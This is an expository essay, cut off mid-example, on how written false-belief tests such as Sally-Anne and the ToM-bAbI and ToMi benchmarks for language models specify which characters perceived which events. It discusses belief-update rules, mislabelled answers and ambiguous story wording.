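# How false-belief tests for language models specify which characters saw which events

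## What a false-belief test asks, and why the answer depends on who saw what

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and other mental states to oneself and to others. Psychologists have mainly used false-belief tests to study how children acquire it. In these tests, a character in a short scene misses a change and so keeps a belief that is no longer true, and the test-taker must predict what that character will think or do. AI researchers now give written versions of these scenes to language models. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts more than ten recent benchmarks (standard question sets with marked answers) in this area and traces most of them to established psychological tests.

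The best known of these is the Sally-Anne test, from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985). An experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, where Sally still believes it is. Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015) report in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic* that most typically developing children over four give that answer, while younger ones point to the box. Autistic children usually pass only at a later age. Baron-Cohen and his co-authors had predicted this kind of difficulty and used typically developing children and children with Down's syndrome as comparison groups.

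The Sally-Anne test takes its design from a puppet version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. In the best-known story in that version, a boy named Maxi puts away some chocolate and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he cannot see. The paper's abstract, reprinted on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, gives results for two such stories. No child aged three to four pointed to the object's original place in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Bloom and German (2000) describe the Sally-Anne test as a simplification of this earlier task for children with autism, and say the simplified test then became the standard version.

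A child who guesses between two containers will be right half the time, so experimenters ask two more questions in addition to the one about Sally's belief.

- The belief question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?", separates a child who answers from Sally's point of view from one who simply reports where the marble is.
- The reality question, "Where is the marble really?", catches a child who said "basket" only because she failed to follow the move. Her answer about Sally was right, but she attributed no false belief to anyone.
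- The memory question, "Where was the marble in the beginning?", catches a child who said "box" because he had forgotten the basket. His mistake is a lapse of memory and shows little about his grasp of belief.

Forgetting explained few of the errors in Wimmer and Perner's study, where only about a fifth of the four- to six-year-olds who answered wrongly had misremembered the first location. The reality question matters more for scoring. Le, Boureau and Nickel (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*, point out that a correct answer about a false belief is meaningful only if the answer about reality is also correct, and they count a story as passed only when every question about it is answered correctly.

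Bloom and German say a child must work out, among other things, that Sally could not have observed the switch, but no control question checks this. A child who thinks Sally was watching through the doorway will answer "box", get the reality and memory questions right, and be recorded as not understanding false belief, even though his prediction follows from what he thinks Sally saw.

### From the event to the action

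The expected answer rests on a chain of four links:

event → perception → belief → action

Anne moves the marble (event). Anne perceives the move and Sally does not (perception). Sally therefore still believes the marble is in the basket (belief), and because she wants the marble, she looks there (action). A character's perceptual access to something is whether she could see, hear or otherwise perceive it at a given moment. Perception inference is working out who perceived the event, and perception-to-belief inference is working out what a character believes, given what she perceived.

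Each arrow depends on an assumption. Sally missed the move, which implies only that she did not learn of it. Concluding that she still believes the object is in the basket requires assuming that beliefs persist until something changes them. Blackburn and his co-authors call this a "principle of inertia" and find it in all three of the logical formalisations of the Sally-Anne test that they compare. The step from belief to action also requires a desire. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) discuss models in which the reasoner selects a content for the agent's belief and an action for the agent's desire. Wimmer and Perner tested this link by continuing their stories so that the protagonist wanted either to deceive a rival about the object's location or to inform a friend truthfully. When children had correctly said where the protagonist would search, 85% of the time they also had him send the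 friend to the place where he believed the object was, and the rival to a place he believed was wrong but where the object actually was.

Children learn part of the link between perception and belief before they pass false-belief tests. Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant (1990), among others, found that children of three or four judge that a person knows what a container holds if that person has looked inside, and doesn't know otherwise. Rakoczy and Proft (2022) make the more general claim that children keep track of who has had access to an event before they keep track of beliefs that may be false. Children's early rule is crude, and in the experiments of *Conceptual perspective taking* (1988), those from about four to six tended to behave as if an observer who saw part of an object would know what the object was.

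According to *Discrimination of False Response from Object Reality in False Belief Test*, two- and three-year-olds can understand that seeing leads to knowing and still answer the belief question based on what is actually true. A wrong answer of "box" could therefore come from a failure at any of several steps, and the answer alone does not show which.

### When the character does see the move

A true-belief control is a matched story in which the character sees the change. If Sally watches Anne move the marble to the box, the right answer is "box". Without such a control, anyone who always named the first location would pass every false-belief story. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, explain that experimenters originally introduced the control to check whether young children who failed the false-belief story could follow the plot. They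 could, but at around four, when children begin to pass the false-belief story, they surprisingly begin to fail the true-belief one. They predict that a character who watched the move will search in the old place, and they recover only at about eight to ten.

William Fabricius and colleagues take this as a sign that four- and five-year-olds do not reason about beliefs at all. On their account, children assume that someone who can see an object knows where it is and will look in the right place, while someone who can't see it doesn't know and will look in the wrong place. When a story has only two containers, the wrong place must be the other container, so children can answer "basket" for the absent Sally without considering what she believes. In many true-belief stories, the character watches the move, then leaves and comes back, which keeps the plot parallel to the false-belief version.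 She cannot see the hidden object when she returns, so a child using this shortcut concludes that she does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place.

Schidelko and Rakoczy favour another explanation, which is that asking where the character will look seems too obvious when everyone present has just watched the object move. Children old enough to wonder why an adult is asking then suspect a trick. To separate the two accounts, they tested 165 children aged four to seven on stories about a cat that sees a flower change boxes. In some versions, the cat then left and returned, and the experimenter asked where it would look "first", without reminding the children what it had seen. These features should trigger the shortcut. In others, the cat stayed after the move, and the experimenter stressed that it had seen everything. Some versions of each kind also included a cow that had missed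 the move, which gave the experimenter a reason to ask about the cat.

Children who had passed an ordinary false-belief test answered correctly only 20% of the time when the cat left and returned and there was no cow. Changing either feature raised performance above chance. When the cat left and returned but the cow was there for contrast, children tended to answer correctly about both animals, even though the shortcut should have led them to choose the wrong box for both.

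Fabricius replied that older children might have produced this result, since the four-and-a-half-year-olds as a group did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that his reanalysis included children who had failed the initial false-belief test. Among those who had passed it, every age group got at least 75% right. That seems the appropriate comparison, because the puzzle concerns children who already pass. Rakoczy and Schidelko acknowledge, however, that their analysis of this condition was formally exploratory. They also accept that a milder version of Fabricius's view could be right, in which children do understand belief but sometimes fall back on the shortcut.

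For test designers, the more useful finding is that children's answers changed with how the test presented a character's access to events. In *The ‘True Belief Error’ in 4- to 6-Year-Old Children*, Huemer, Gruber and colleagues (2019) replicated the error and made it disappear by ensuring that the protagonist had the relevant knowledge. This suggests that some children don't assume a character has taken in an event just because the character was in the room.

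### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order question, such as "Where will Sally look?", concerns what one character believes about the world, while a second-order question concerns what one character believes about another's belief. Perner and Wimmer introduced the standard second-order example in 1985, and Nematzadeh, Burns and colleagues (2018) retell it in *Evaluating Theory of Mind in Question Answering*. John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park, and the ice-cream man tells them he will stay there until later in the afternoon. Mary goes home. The man then changes his mind and tells John that he is moving to the church. On his way he meets Mary and tells her too. The test question is "Where does John think Mary will go for ice cream?"

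The answer is the park. Both children know where the van is, so neither has a false belief about it. John is mistaken about Mary, because he does not know she has heard the news. Perner and Wimmer found that six- and seven-year-olds could answer such questions, and Blackburn and colleagues put the usual age of passing between five and seven. Researchers still disagree about whether the delay reflects a new concept or just a longer story with more to keep in mind.

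The reader now has to track who heard about the van and also who knows that the other heard. One of the control questions, whether Mary knows that the van is at the church, checks the first directly, which the Sally-Anne controls never do. The second is easy to leave out when retelling the story. The abridged story in Blackburn and colleagues states explicitly that neither child knows the other has been informed. The summary in Le and colleagues omits this, so a reader has to infer from the man's meeting Mary on the way that John was somewhere else and saw nothing. The summary works for its intended readers, who know the test, but if it were used as a test item, it would lack a fact needed to support the marked answer.

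### From the stage to the page

A child watching the Sally-Anne test sees the doll leave, the boundary of the room and the box that hides the marble, whereas a reader must infer such details from sentences. "Sally leaves the room" does not mention a wall, a closed door or where Sally is looking, and "Anne puts the marble in the box" does not specify whether anyone can see into the box. Readers usually fill in these details without noticing, because storytellers do not normally mention a departure unless it matters. But the sentences would still be true if Sally had stopped outside to look through the keyhole, as she does in a variant that Blackburn and colleagues mention.

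Staging does not remove the problem entirely. *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* discusses an experiment by Király and colleagues in which an agent wore sunglasses while an object changed places. Children learned only later that the glasses were opaque, so the agent could not have seen the move. Telling children whether a character has access to an event also makes some difference, even when they can see the scene themselves. Huang and Liu (2024), in *Verbal Perceptual Prompts Facilitate Children’s Sensitivity to False Beliefs*, showed animations to 58 children aged five to six and told about half of them whether the character had access to the coming event. In the false-belief scenes, the prompted children looked slightly less towards the object's real location.

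On the page, a single sentence can carry the whole answer. Take this story:

1. Sally puts her marble in the basket and leaves the room.
2. Anne moves the marble to the box.
3. The basket and the box are both shut, and nobody can see inside them.
4. Sally comes back into the room.

With all four lines in place, and on the usual assumption that Sally saw nothing from outside, she will look for her marble in the basket. Without the third line, the story is consistent with two answers. A reader who pictures closed containers will still answer "basket", while one who pictures an open box on a table, and supposes that Sally notices the marble as she walks in, will answer "box".

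Researchers have marked this sequence both ways. In the 1985 test, Sally leaves, the marble moves, Sally returns, and the right answer is the old location, because the marble is hidden. Nematzadeh and colleagues, who generated written stories with a program, assumed that every container was transparent, so anyone entering a room learned where the objects in it were. When their Sally leaves, misses the move and returns, the answer marked correct is the new location. A reader who treats the fridge and pantry in their example as ordinary ones will choose the old location and be marked wrong. A system trained on thousands of these stories might learn the convention from the marked answers, but a language model given a single story has no marked answers to learn from.

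A sentence like the third line above is a disambiguating sentence, which settles a fact that the answer marked correct depends on. Without one, a reply of "box" may come from a reader who cannot represent a false belief, or from one who represents beliefs well but has imagined an open box. Both would answer the reality and memory questions correctly, but a tester could distinguish them by asking whether Sally could see the marble when she came back.

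## How a story generator turns presence into belief

Training neural networks on false-belief stories takes thousands of them, so researchers use programs to write the stories. Nematzadeh and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 examples this way. Their dataset is usually called ToM-bAbI, after bAbI, an earlier Facebook collection of reasoning puzzles in which a question follows a few short sentences. A year later Le and colleagues released ToMi, a less predictable successor. Programs can also produce new stories on demand, which helps when a language model's training data may include the classic ones. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) presents StorySim, a generator intended partly to avoid this problem.

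A generator also needs a rule for working out the answer to each question. It records which room each character is in, assumes that characters see what happens in the room they are in, and computes their beliefs from that. The rule has to cover cases that a storyteller would rarely consider, such as what Sally learns when she walks back into the kitchen.

### From a cast list to a story

The ToM-bAbI program works from a grammar, which lists the available people and objects and what each can do. Sally is an agent and an apple is an object, so the program can have Sally move the apple. Every story then follows one of three templates. The longest, the second-order false-belief story, goes like this:

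1. Anne comes into the kitchen.
2. Sally comes into the kitchen.
3. The milk is in the fridge.
4. Sally leaves the kitchen.
5. Anne moves the milk to the pantry.
6. Anne leaves the kitchen.
7. Sally comes back into the kitchen.

The false-belief template stops after line 5, with Sally still outside. The true-belief template also stops there but omits line 4, so Sally is present when Anne moves the milk. Each story comes with a memory question, a reality question, a first-order question ("Where will Sally look for the milk?") or a second-order question ("Where does Anne think that Sally searches for the milk?"). The marked answers are as follows:

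| Question | True belief | False belief | Second-order false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| Reality | pantry | pantry | pantry |
| First-order | pantry | fridge | pantry |
| Second-order | pantry | fridge | fridge |

Because the templates never vary, this table is enough to answer every question in the dataset. ToMi shuffles the events, so its program has to work out the beliefs afresh for each story. Le and colleagues give the procedure as pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) in a supplement to their paper:

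1. The program picks two rooms, an object in one of them, the container that holds it, and a second container in the same room.
2. It picks two characters and decides at random which of them plays Sally, who will leave, and which plays Anne, who will move the object.
3. It writes that both characters enter the room, and then that the object is in its container.
4. It chooses between a short and a long continuation. In the short one, Anne moves the object and Sally leaves, in either order. In the long one, Sally leaves and later enters either the same room or the other one, and Anne's move comes before, between or after these two events. If Sally's entry comes last, a coin toss decides whether Anne leaves just beforehand.
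5. It may add distractors, which have no bearing on the answer. A third character may enter a room and perhaps leave again, and up to two sentences may state someone's likes or dislikes.
6. It uses the characters' beliefs to classify the story as true-belief, false-belief or second-order false-belief, and discards it if there are already enough of that type.

The program discards most of its drafts. It produces a story like the seven-line one above only when it selects the long continuation (one chance in two), puts Anne's move between Sally's exit and her entry (one in three), sends Anne out (one in two) and brings Sally back to the original room (one in two). If these choices are evenly weighted, that happens once in 24 drafts. Because the output must contain equal numbers of all three story types, the program keeps only about one draft in eight.

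### The belief record and its update rule

The belief record is a set of tables. *Hi-ToM_Dataset / oracle.py*, a program file from a later generator, contains a complete example. It stores the true locations of characters, containers and objects separately from what the characters believe. The first-order table has an entry for each combination of character and object, such as where Sally believes the milk is. The second-order table has an entry for each pair of characters and each object, such as where Anne believes that Sally believes the milk is. The tables continue to the fourth order. With five characters, each object has 5 first-order entries, 25 second-order entries and 625 fourth-order entries.

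All the entries start blank, and the program changes each table with a separate instruction. Changing Sally's own belief therefore does not change the entries for what others believe about her. If the programmer forgets one of these instructions, the tables become inconsistent.

To state the rule for changing them, let L(o, t) be the container that holds object o just after event t. Let W(o, t) be the witness set of event t with respect to o, meaning the characters to whom that event reveals where o is. Then:

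- A believes that o is in L(o, t), where t is the latest event for which A is in W(o, t).
- A believes that C believes that o is in L(o, t), where t is the latest event for which A and C are both in W(o, t).

A character therefore believes the object is where they last saw it, and a nested belief changes only when everyone in the chain witnesses the move. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) applies the same principle to chains of any length with SymbolicToM, a program that tracks characters' beliefs for a language model. In one example, Bob moves some celery while Charles watches, after Alice has left the room. The program updates what Bob and Charles believe and what each thinks the other believes. It doesn't change Alice's beliefs or what the two men think she believes.

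The witness set has to be specific to the object. Suppose Sally leaves the kitchen, Anne moves the milk to the pantry, and Sally then walks into the hall. Sally witnesses her own arrival in the hall. If that event counted as her latest information about the milk, the rule would set her belief to the milk's location at that moment, the pantry, even though she could not have learned this from anything in the hall.

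Arodi and Cheung (2021), in *Textual Time Travel*, set out three assumptions that justify a rule of this kind:

- **Local perception.** Characters are aware of the objects and people in their current location and of nothing elsewhere. This determines the witness sets.
- **Recency.** Characters take the latest information they have about something to be correct. This is why the rule looks for the latest event.
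- **Reciprocity.** Characters assume that everyone else also follows local perception and recency. This lets Anne work out what Sally believes from what she has seen Sally witness.

To test the assumptions, Arodi and Cheung built them into a neural network that saves a snapshot of its memory after every sentence. For a first-order question, the network answers from the snapshot taken when the character left for good, or from the last snapshot if the character stayed or came back. For a second-order question, it uses the earlier of the two characters' snapshots. The network averaged 94% accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions, compared with 83% for a standard network that always answers from its final memory. The assumptions evidently account for much of how ToMi assigns its answers.

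Information about who was present is not enough for a network to answer false-belief questions reliably. Nematzadeh and colleagues tested a model, designed earlier by Erin Grant and colleagues, that has a separate memory for each character and adds a sentence to that memory only if the character is present for it. Sally's memory therefore doesn't include a move she missed. The model still did poorly when asked where Sally would look in the false-belief story, because it also had to learn to use Sally's memory for questions about Sally.

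### When Sally comes back

Applied to the seven-line story, the rule gives these entries:

| After this event | Milk is in | Sally believes | Anne believes | Anne believes that Sally believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. The milk is in the fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 4. Sally leaves | fridge | fridge | fridge | fridge |
| 5. Anne moves the milk | pantry | fridge | pantry | fridge |
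| 6. Anne leaves | pantry | fridge | pantry | fridge |
| 7. Sally comes back | pantry | pantry if containers are transparent, fridge if opaque | pantry | fridge |

Nobody disputes the entries through line 6, but the entry for line 7 depends on ToM-bAbI's convention that all containers are transparent. Under that convention, Sally joins the witness set when she returns, and she will look in the pantry. If the containers were opaque, she would not join it and would look in the fridge. Anne has left by then, so her belief about Sally stays the same either way.

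The convention also determines whether the story works as a second-order test, which requires Anne to be wrong about what Sally believes. With transparent containers, she is wrong, because Sally learns the new location on her return without Anne knowing. Sally's return thus serves the same purpose as Mary's chance meeting with the ice-cream man. With opaque containers, Anne correctly expects Sally to look in the fridge, so the story is an ordinary false-belief story with two extra lines.

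Nematzadeh and colleagues considered showing more explicitly how Sally finds out, with a sentence such as "Sally looks inside the pantry." This would work even with opaque containers, but a network could learn to give a fixed answer whenever that sentence appeared. They chose transparent containers instead, to keep the three kinds of story as similar as possible.

The false-belief template ends with Sally outside the kitchen. To look for the milk, she must come back in, and by that convention she would then see it in the pantry. The marked answer, "fridge", therefore makes sense only if the question asks where she expects to find the milk before she returns.

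Transparency also made the dataset harder to learn. Nematzadeh and colleagues trained a memory network, which stores a story's sentences and learns which ones to use for a given question. Its median accuracy was around 50% when they asked where Sally would look in the two kinds of false-belief story. They suspected that the network could not easily learn different answers to the same question about such similar stories. So they changed the marked answer from "pantry" to "fridge" for stories in which Sally returns, and median accuracy rose to nearly 100% for every kind of story and question.

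They describe the changed answers as incorrect, which is true under their convention, but the same answers would be correct if the containers were opaque. So at least part of the network's trouble was in learning what Sally learns by returning, which is separate from understanding that she missed the move. The high score after the change is weak evidence that the network understood even that she missed the move, since it could now answer "fridge" whenever someone had left before the move. The original convention was also learnable, since Le and colleagues later trained the same type of network to score 100% on the simpler version of ToM-bAbI, which has one such episode per story.

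ToM-bAbI has no questions about where Sally thinks Anne will look, but ToMi includes second-order questions in both directions. For the seven-line story, the update rule gives "fridge", because line 3 describes the last event in which both women saw where the milk was. Many readers would probably say "pantry", because Sally left Anne alone with the milk and came back to find it somewhere else, so she could reasonably conclude that Anne had moved it. The rule does not account for this inference.

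Arodi and Cheung's method of choosing a snapshot happens to give "pantry" for this question, because Anne leaves for good at line 6, after the move. But it picks the same snapshot for the question of where Anne thinks Sally will look, and the right answer to that question is "fridge". The earlier of two characters' final exits is not always the last time they were together, since one of them may already have been out of the room. Arodi and Cheung still report 95% accuracy on second-order false-belief questions with this method. Either such cases were rare in their test set, or their program handled them better than their description implies.

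### What ToMi does with a returning character

Published accounts of ToMi differ on line 7. Arodi and Cheung write that a character who re-enters the room learns the object's final location. Sclar and colleagues describe the containers as opaque and write that a character knows the new location if and only if they were in the room when the object moved. Sally therefore looks in the pantry on the first account and in the fridge on the second.

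The pseudocode for ToMi relies on an "oracle", the part of the program that keeps track of beliefs, but doesn't give the rule for updating them. The rest of the procedure is still strong evidence for Arodi and Cheung's account. Each story contains only one move. If presence at the move were all that mattered, a story could turn out in only two ways. Either Sally sees the move and everyone is right about everything, or she misses it and remains wrong about the object to the end. No story could have both characters right about the object and one of them wrong about what the other believes, which is how Arodi and Cheung describe the second-order type. The program keeps going until it has enough stories of every type, so it would never stop.

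The coin toss in the fourth step also suggests that Sally learns something by entering the room. The toss decides whether Anne is still there when Sally comes in, which otherwise wouldn't affect any answer.

Arodi and Cheung also knew the generator better, because they corrected its code and used it to produce a new dataset. And SymbolicToM doesn't follow Sclar and colleagues' description of ToMi. When a character enters a room, the program gives that character everything it has connected to the room, including what the containers hold, and deletes the character's outdated beliefs. Once the program has placed the pantry in the kitchen, Sally will look in the pantry when she returns.

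ToMi therefore very likely follows ToM-bAbI and lets a returning character see where the object is. Sclar and colleagues' "if and only if" is accurate for stories in which nobody comes back, and their plot summary mentions only a possible departure. But a researcher who followed their description when writing new stories in which a character returns would mark "fridge" where ToMi marks "pantry".

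### Wrong answers from an incomplete record

While examining their model's mistakes, Arodi and Cheung found that some of ToMi's marked answers were wrong. In one story, Liam, Chloe and Hunter go into the master bedroom, and Chloe leaves. The pineapple is in the green cupboard. Liam leaves, and Hunter then moves the pineapple to the blue pantry. The question is where Liam thinks Hunter will search for it, and ToMi's marked answer is the blue pantry.

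Liam and Hunter are both in the room when the story places the pineapple in the green cupboard, so each believes it is there and believes that the other does too. Liam then leaves, and only Hunter sees the pineapple being moved. The move should change Hunter's belief but not Liam's belief about Hunter, so the right answer is the green cupboard. ToMi's answer is the place where Hunter will actually search, which Liam could know only if he had somehow learned of the move.

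Arodi and Cheung found that the program failed to update its belief record correctly in two situations, when a character left before the move, as Liam does, and when a character entered a different room. In their example of the second, Noah leaves the pantry, Aria moves a melon there from a blue bathtub to a red drawer, and Noah then enters the kitchen. ToMi's marked answer was that Noah thinks Aria will search in the red drawer, as though he had learned about the move by entering the kitchen.

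In both stories, the faulty answer is the object's real location, so a model that always reported where things were would have been marked right and one that followed the characters' perspectives would have been marked wrong. The memory and reality questions could not reveal the fault, because their answers were correct. Under Le and colleagues' all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong label was enough to fail a model that had understood the whole story.

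The faulty labels may also have distorted the original results. In Le and colleagues' tests, the best network answered 37% of second-order false-belief questions correctly. When Arodi and Cheung trained the same type of network on their corrected dataset, it answered 89% correctly. On first-order questions, where they reported no faults, accuracy rose much less, from 55% to 68%. This is what one would expect if contradictory labels had made the second-order questions hard to learn. But the two teams trained their networks separately and on different stories, so other differences could have contributed.

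Arodi and Cheung corrected the program and generated 1,000 new stories. Sclar and colleagues also corrected the mislabelled second-order questions in their version of ToMi, and added sentences saying which room each container is in. Scores on ToMi's second-order questions are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version.

### Sentences that describe a state

In the pineapple story, Chloe leaves the bedroom before the text mentions that the pineapple is in the green cupboard. Where does she think it is?

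The sentence about the pineapple gives its location, but the story doesn't describe anyone putting it there. It may have been in the cupboard all along, in which case Chloe could have seen it while she was in the room, or someone may have put it there after she left, in which case she would not know where it is. If anything, the switch to the present tense ("is in") among past-tense events makes the sentence sound like background information that was true from the start.

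A program that updates beliefs one sentence at a time in effect chooses the second reading. It treats the description as an event at that point in the story, and since Chloe has gone, her entry for the pineapple stays blank. Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a story is told in chronological order. This assumption is usually safe for actions in stories this simple, but it is riskier for states, because a state can begin long before the narrator mentions it.

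ToMi avoids the difficulty by having both main characters enter before the sentence about the object and stay until after it. Only the third character, a distractor, can be absent at that point. None of ToMi's questions are about that character's beliefs, so Chloe's early exit never affects an answer.

A designer who wants to ask about every character loses this protection. To compensate, the designer can state where the object is before anyone leaves, or accept "she doesn't know" as an answer. ToMi doesn't accept that answer, because all its answers are containers.

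State sentences are also a problem if the containers are meant to be opaque. In the milk story, nobody puts the milk in the fridge or looks inside. If the fridge is shut and opaque, Sally can't tell from being in the kitchen at line 3 that the milk is there. She can have a false belief about it only if everyone in the room is taken to know what the sentence states, whatever they could see. The simplest fix is to replace the description with an action that the character performs or watches, as in the original test, where Sally puts the marble in the basket herself.

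## Rooms, containers and what can be seen from elsewhere

"The milk is in the fridge" leaves out which room the fridge is in. This makes no difference in a story with one room, but many of ToMi's stories have two, and the answers marked correct depend on who was in the room with the object. A reader who puts the container in the wrong room will also be wrong about who saw the object.

### Where is the basket?

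Sclar and colleagues show the problem with a story built on one of ToMi's templates. With an apple and a pantry as the nouns, and slightly reworded, it goes like this:

1. Oliver goes into the front yard.
2. Ethan goes into the front yard.
3. Liam goes into the kitchen.
4. The apple is in the basket.
5. Ethan leaves the front yard.
6. Ethan goes into the kitchen.
7. Oliver moves the apple to the pantry.

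The question is where Ethan thinks the apple is, and the marked answer is the basket.

Lines 1 and 2 put Oliver and Ethan in the front yard. Line 3 is a distractor, but it introduces a second place just before the apple appears. By line 4, the basket could be in the yard or in the kitchen, and the kitchen is the place the reader has just heard about. Lines 5 and 6 take Ethan to the kitchen. Only line 7 gives any evidence of where the basket is, and the reader has to work backwards from it:

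- Oliver went into the front yard and no later line moves him, so he is still there at line 7.
- He can only move an apple that is where he is, so the apple is in the front yard.
- The apple has been in the basket since line 4, so the basket is in the front yard too.

Ethan saw the apple in the basket because he was in the yard at line 4, but he had left by line 7 and missed the move. Sclar and colleagues call this three-hop reasoning. They add that the reasoning works only if the reader knows that ToMi's characters never change rooms without a sentence describing it.

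The pantry's location depends on the same convention. If Oliver stays in the yard throughout, the pantry must be there as well. A reader who finds that unlikely can suppose instead that Oliver walked into the kitchen without the narrator mentioning it, which gives several other versions of events:

| Basket is in | Pantry is in | What Ethan sees from the kitchen | Where he thinks the apple is |
|---|---|---|---|
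| front yard | front yard | nothing | basket |
| front yard | kitchen | Oliver comes in and puts the apple in the pantry | pantry |
| kitchen | kitchen | Oliver comes in and moves the apple across | pantry |
| kitchen | front yard | Oliver comes in and takes the apple away | somewhere else, perhaps with Oliver |

ToMi's generator has already picked a single room for both containers, but it doesn't write a sentence saying which.

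To see how people read such stories, Sclar and colleagues recruited 20 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read the story with one of two pairs of nouns. When the nouns were a hat and a box, 80% of answers matched the one marked correct, but only 20% did when they were an apple and a pantry. People probably expect a pantry to be in or near a kitchen, where Ethan is standing.

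The sample is small, and Sclar and colleagues do not say how many people saw each version. If ten did, eight answers matched for the hat and box and two for the apple and pantry. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 2% of the time, so the nouns very probably mattered. The size of their effect is far less certain, because the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95% for the hat and box, and from about 5% to 50% for the apple and pantry. Both nouns also changed at once, so the result cannot show that the pantry alone was responsible. It also covers only one template, so it doesn't show how many of ToMi's other stories mislead people in this way.

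Sclar and colleagues write that ambiguous locations force people to rely "incorrectly" on physical common sense. The word "incorrectly" is fair only if the reader knows ToMi's conventions. Someone who sees a single story has no better guide than common sense, which ToMi's random choice of nouns often contradicts. In one of the two mislabelled stories described earlier, the "pantry" is a container in a master bedroom, and in the other it is a room with a bathtub.

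Arodi and Cheung had noticed the missing room two years earlier. Their example matches the Oliver and Ethan story line for line, except for the nouns. Jacob and Lucas go onto a porch, and Hunter goes into an office. An eggplant is in a red suitcase. Lucas leaves the porch and goes into the office, and Jacob then moves the eggplant to a green bottle. The question is where Lucas will look for the eggplant.

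Arodi and Cheung conclude that such stories test spatial reasoning and common sense as well as theory of mind. They list the story among "convoluted examples" and don't propose a fix. Their choice of nouns may understate the problem. A suitcase is no more likely to be in an office than on a porch, so common sense doesn't lead the reader towards a wrong answer, as it does when the story uses a pantry.

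### Adding the missing sentence

Sclar and colleagues' repair is a disambiguating sentence that names the container's room. Their program adds one after every sentence that gives an object's location and after every move. Applied to the apple story, it gives this:

| Original | Repaired |
|---|---|
| Oliver goes into the front yard. | Oliver goes into the front yard. |
| Ethan goes into the front yard. | Ethan goes into the front yard. |
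| Liam goes into the kitchen. | Liam goes into the kitchen. |
| The apple is in the basket. | The apple is in the basket. |
| | The basket is in the front yard. |
| Ethan leaves the front yard. | Ethan leaves the front yard. |
| Ethan goes into the kitchen. | Ethan goes into the kitchen. |
| Oliver moves the apple to the pantry. | Oliver moves the apple to the pantry. |
| | The pantry is in the front yard. |

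Researchers know the result as the Fixed and Disambiguated ToMi. "Fixed" refers to the corrected second-order answers, and "disambiguated" to the added sentences.

The first added sentence makes the three inferences unnecessary, since the reader knows where the basket is while Ethan is still beside it. The second rules out the version in which Oliver carries the apple into the kitchen. A pantry in a front yard is odd and may make a reader pause, but the sentence makes clear which room the apple ended up in. Choosing containers that suit their rooms would remove the oddity.

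The human study used the story without these sentences. The study is good evidence that readers needed the missing fact, but it did not test whether they would accept a pantry in the yard if told about one.

The added sentences are all about containers, so the reader still needs the local-perception assumption to work out what a person can see. Under this assumption, people see everything in their own room and nothing anywhere else.

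### Between one room and the next

The second half of that assumption is weaker, especially for a front yard. Kitchens often have a window, and if this one overlooks the yard, Ethan can watch Oliver put the apple in the pantry while every sentence in the repaired story remains true. The same applies to a porch that is visible from an office, or to two rooms with an open door between them.

*UserHarness* (2026) describes a method that assumes each character sees the moves that happen while that character is present, and this method solves ToMi exactly. But a reader has to know that the assumption applies.

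Stories of this kind are also vague about where people go. In ToMi, a character can leave one room and never be shown entering another. When Arodi and Cheung trained a network to track characters' locations, they marked the location of anyone who had left a room as "unknown" until a sentence placed them somewhere new.

This gap can occur while an object is being moved. Sclar and colleagues wrote longer stories, with two rooms and two moves, to test whether methods that worked on ToMi would also work on them, and included the disambiguating sentences. In the first half of these stories, the second character leaves the first room, the first character moves an object there, and the second character enters the other room only later. During the move, the second character is in no named place and could be just outside the door.

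GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that Sclar and colleagues tested in 2023, got only 1% of the questions about these stories right, mainly because it refused to answer. It typically replied that the text lacked the necessary information. The scoring counted these refusals as failures, which may well be right, since GPT-4 answered 58% of the questions correctly from the same text. But a model that correctly pointed out missing facts would have received the same score.

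*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual task. The model or person being tested receives a list of beliefs and moves characters and objects around until the characters hold those beliefs. In the underlying program, a character who leaves a room is in no room until told to enter one. The version for human participants, who dragged pictures around a screen, showed this as an "individual room", where a character observes nothing.

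One practice task was to make Olivia believe that a laptop was in the desk drawer when it was in the filing cabinet, and to have her finish in the conference room. A participant can put the laptop in the drawer while Olivia watches, send her to an individual room, move the laptop to the cabinet, and then bring her to the conference room. Olivia cannot see or hear the move from the individual room. Containers are opaque in this test, so she also cannot see the laptop by walking past the cabinet.

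It is still unclear whether the people left behind see where someone goes. This doesn't affect Ethan's own belief about the apple, but it can affect what Oliver thinks Ethan believes. Suppose Oliver gives the apple to Liam, who carries it into the kitchen and puts it on the table. If Oliver saw Ethan go into the kitchen, he will expect Ethan to know where the apple is now, but he has no reason to if he saw only that Ethan left the yard. ToMi avoids the question by keeping both containers in one room. StorySim cannot avoid it because its stories are about where people are, and the prompts in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* state that when someone leaves, the people in the same place see where that person goes.

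### Doors and a corridor

GridToM, a dataset of short captioned videos, settles most of these points through the layout of its building. The videos, described in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), show a floor plan from above, with three coloured rooms opening off a corridor. Each room has a door of its own colour, and two triangles represent the characters. A character has to go through the corridor to get from one room to another, so it is always clear where someone is after leaving. There are no containers, because one of the characters moves instead of an object.

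A typical story goes like this:

1. The white character goes from the corridor into the red room and closes the door. The yellow character, still in the corridor, sees this.
2. Yellow goes into the green room.
3. White comes out of the red room, goes into the purple room and closes the door.

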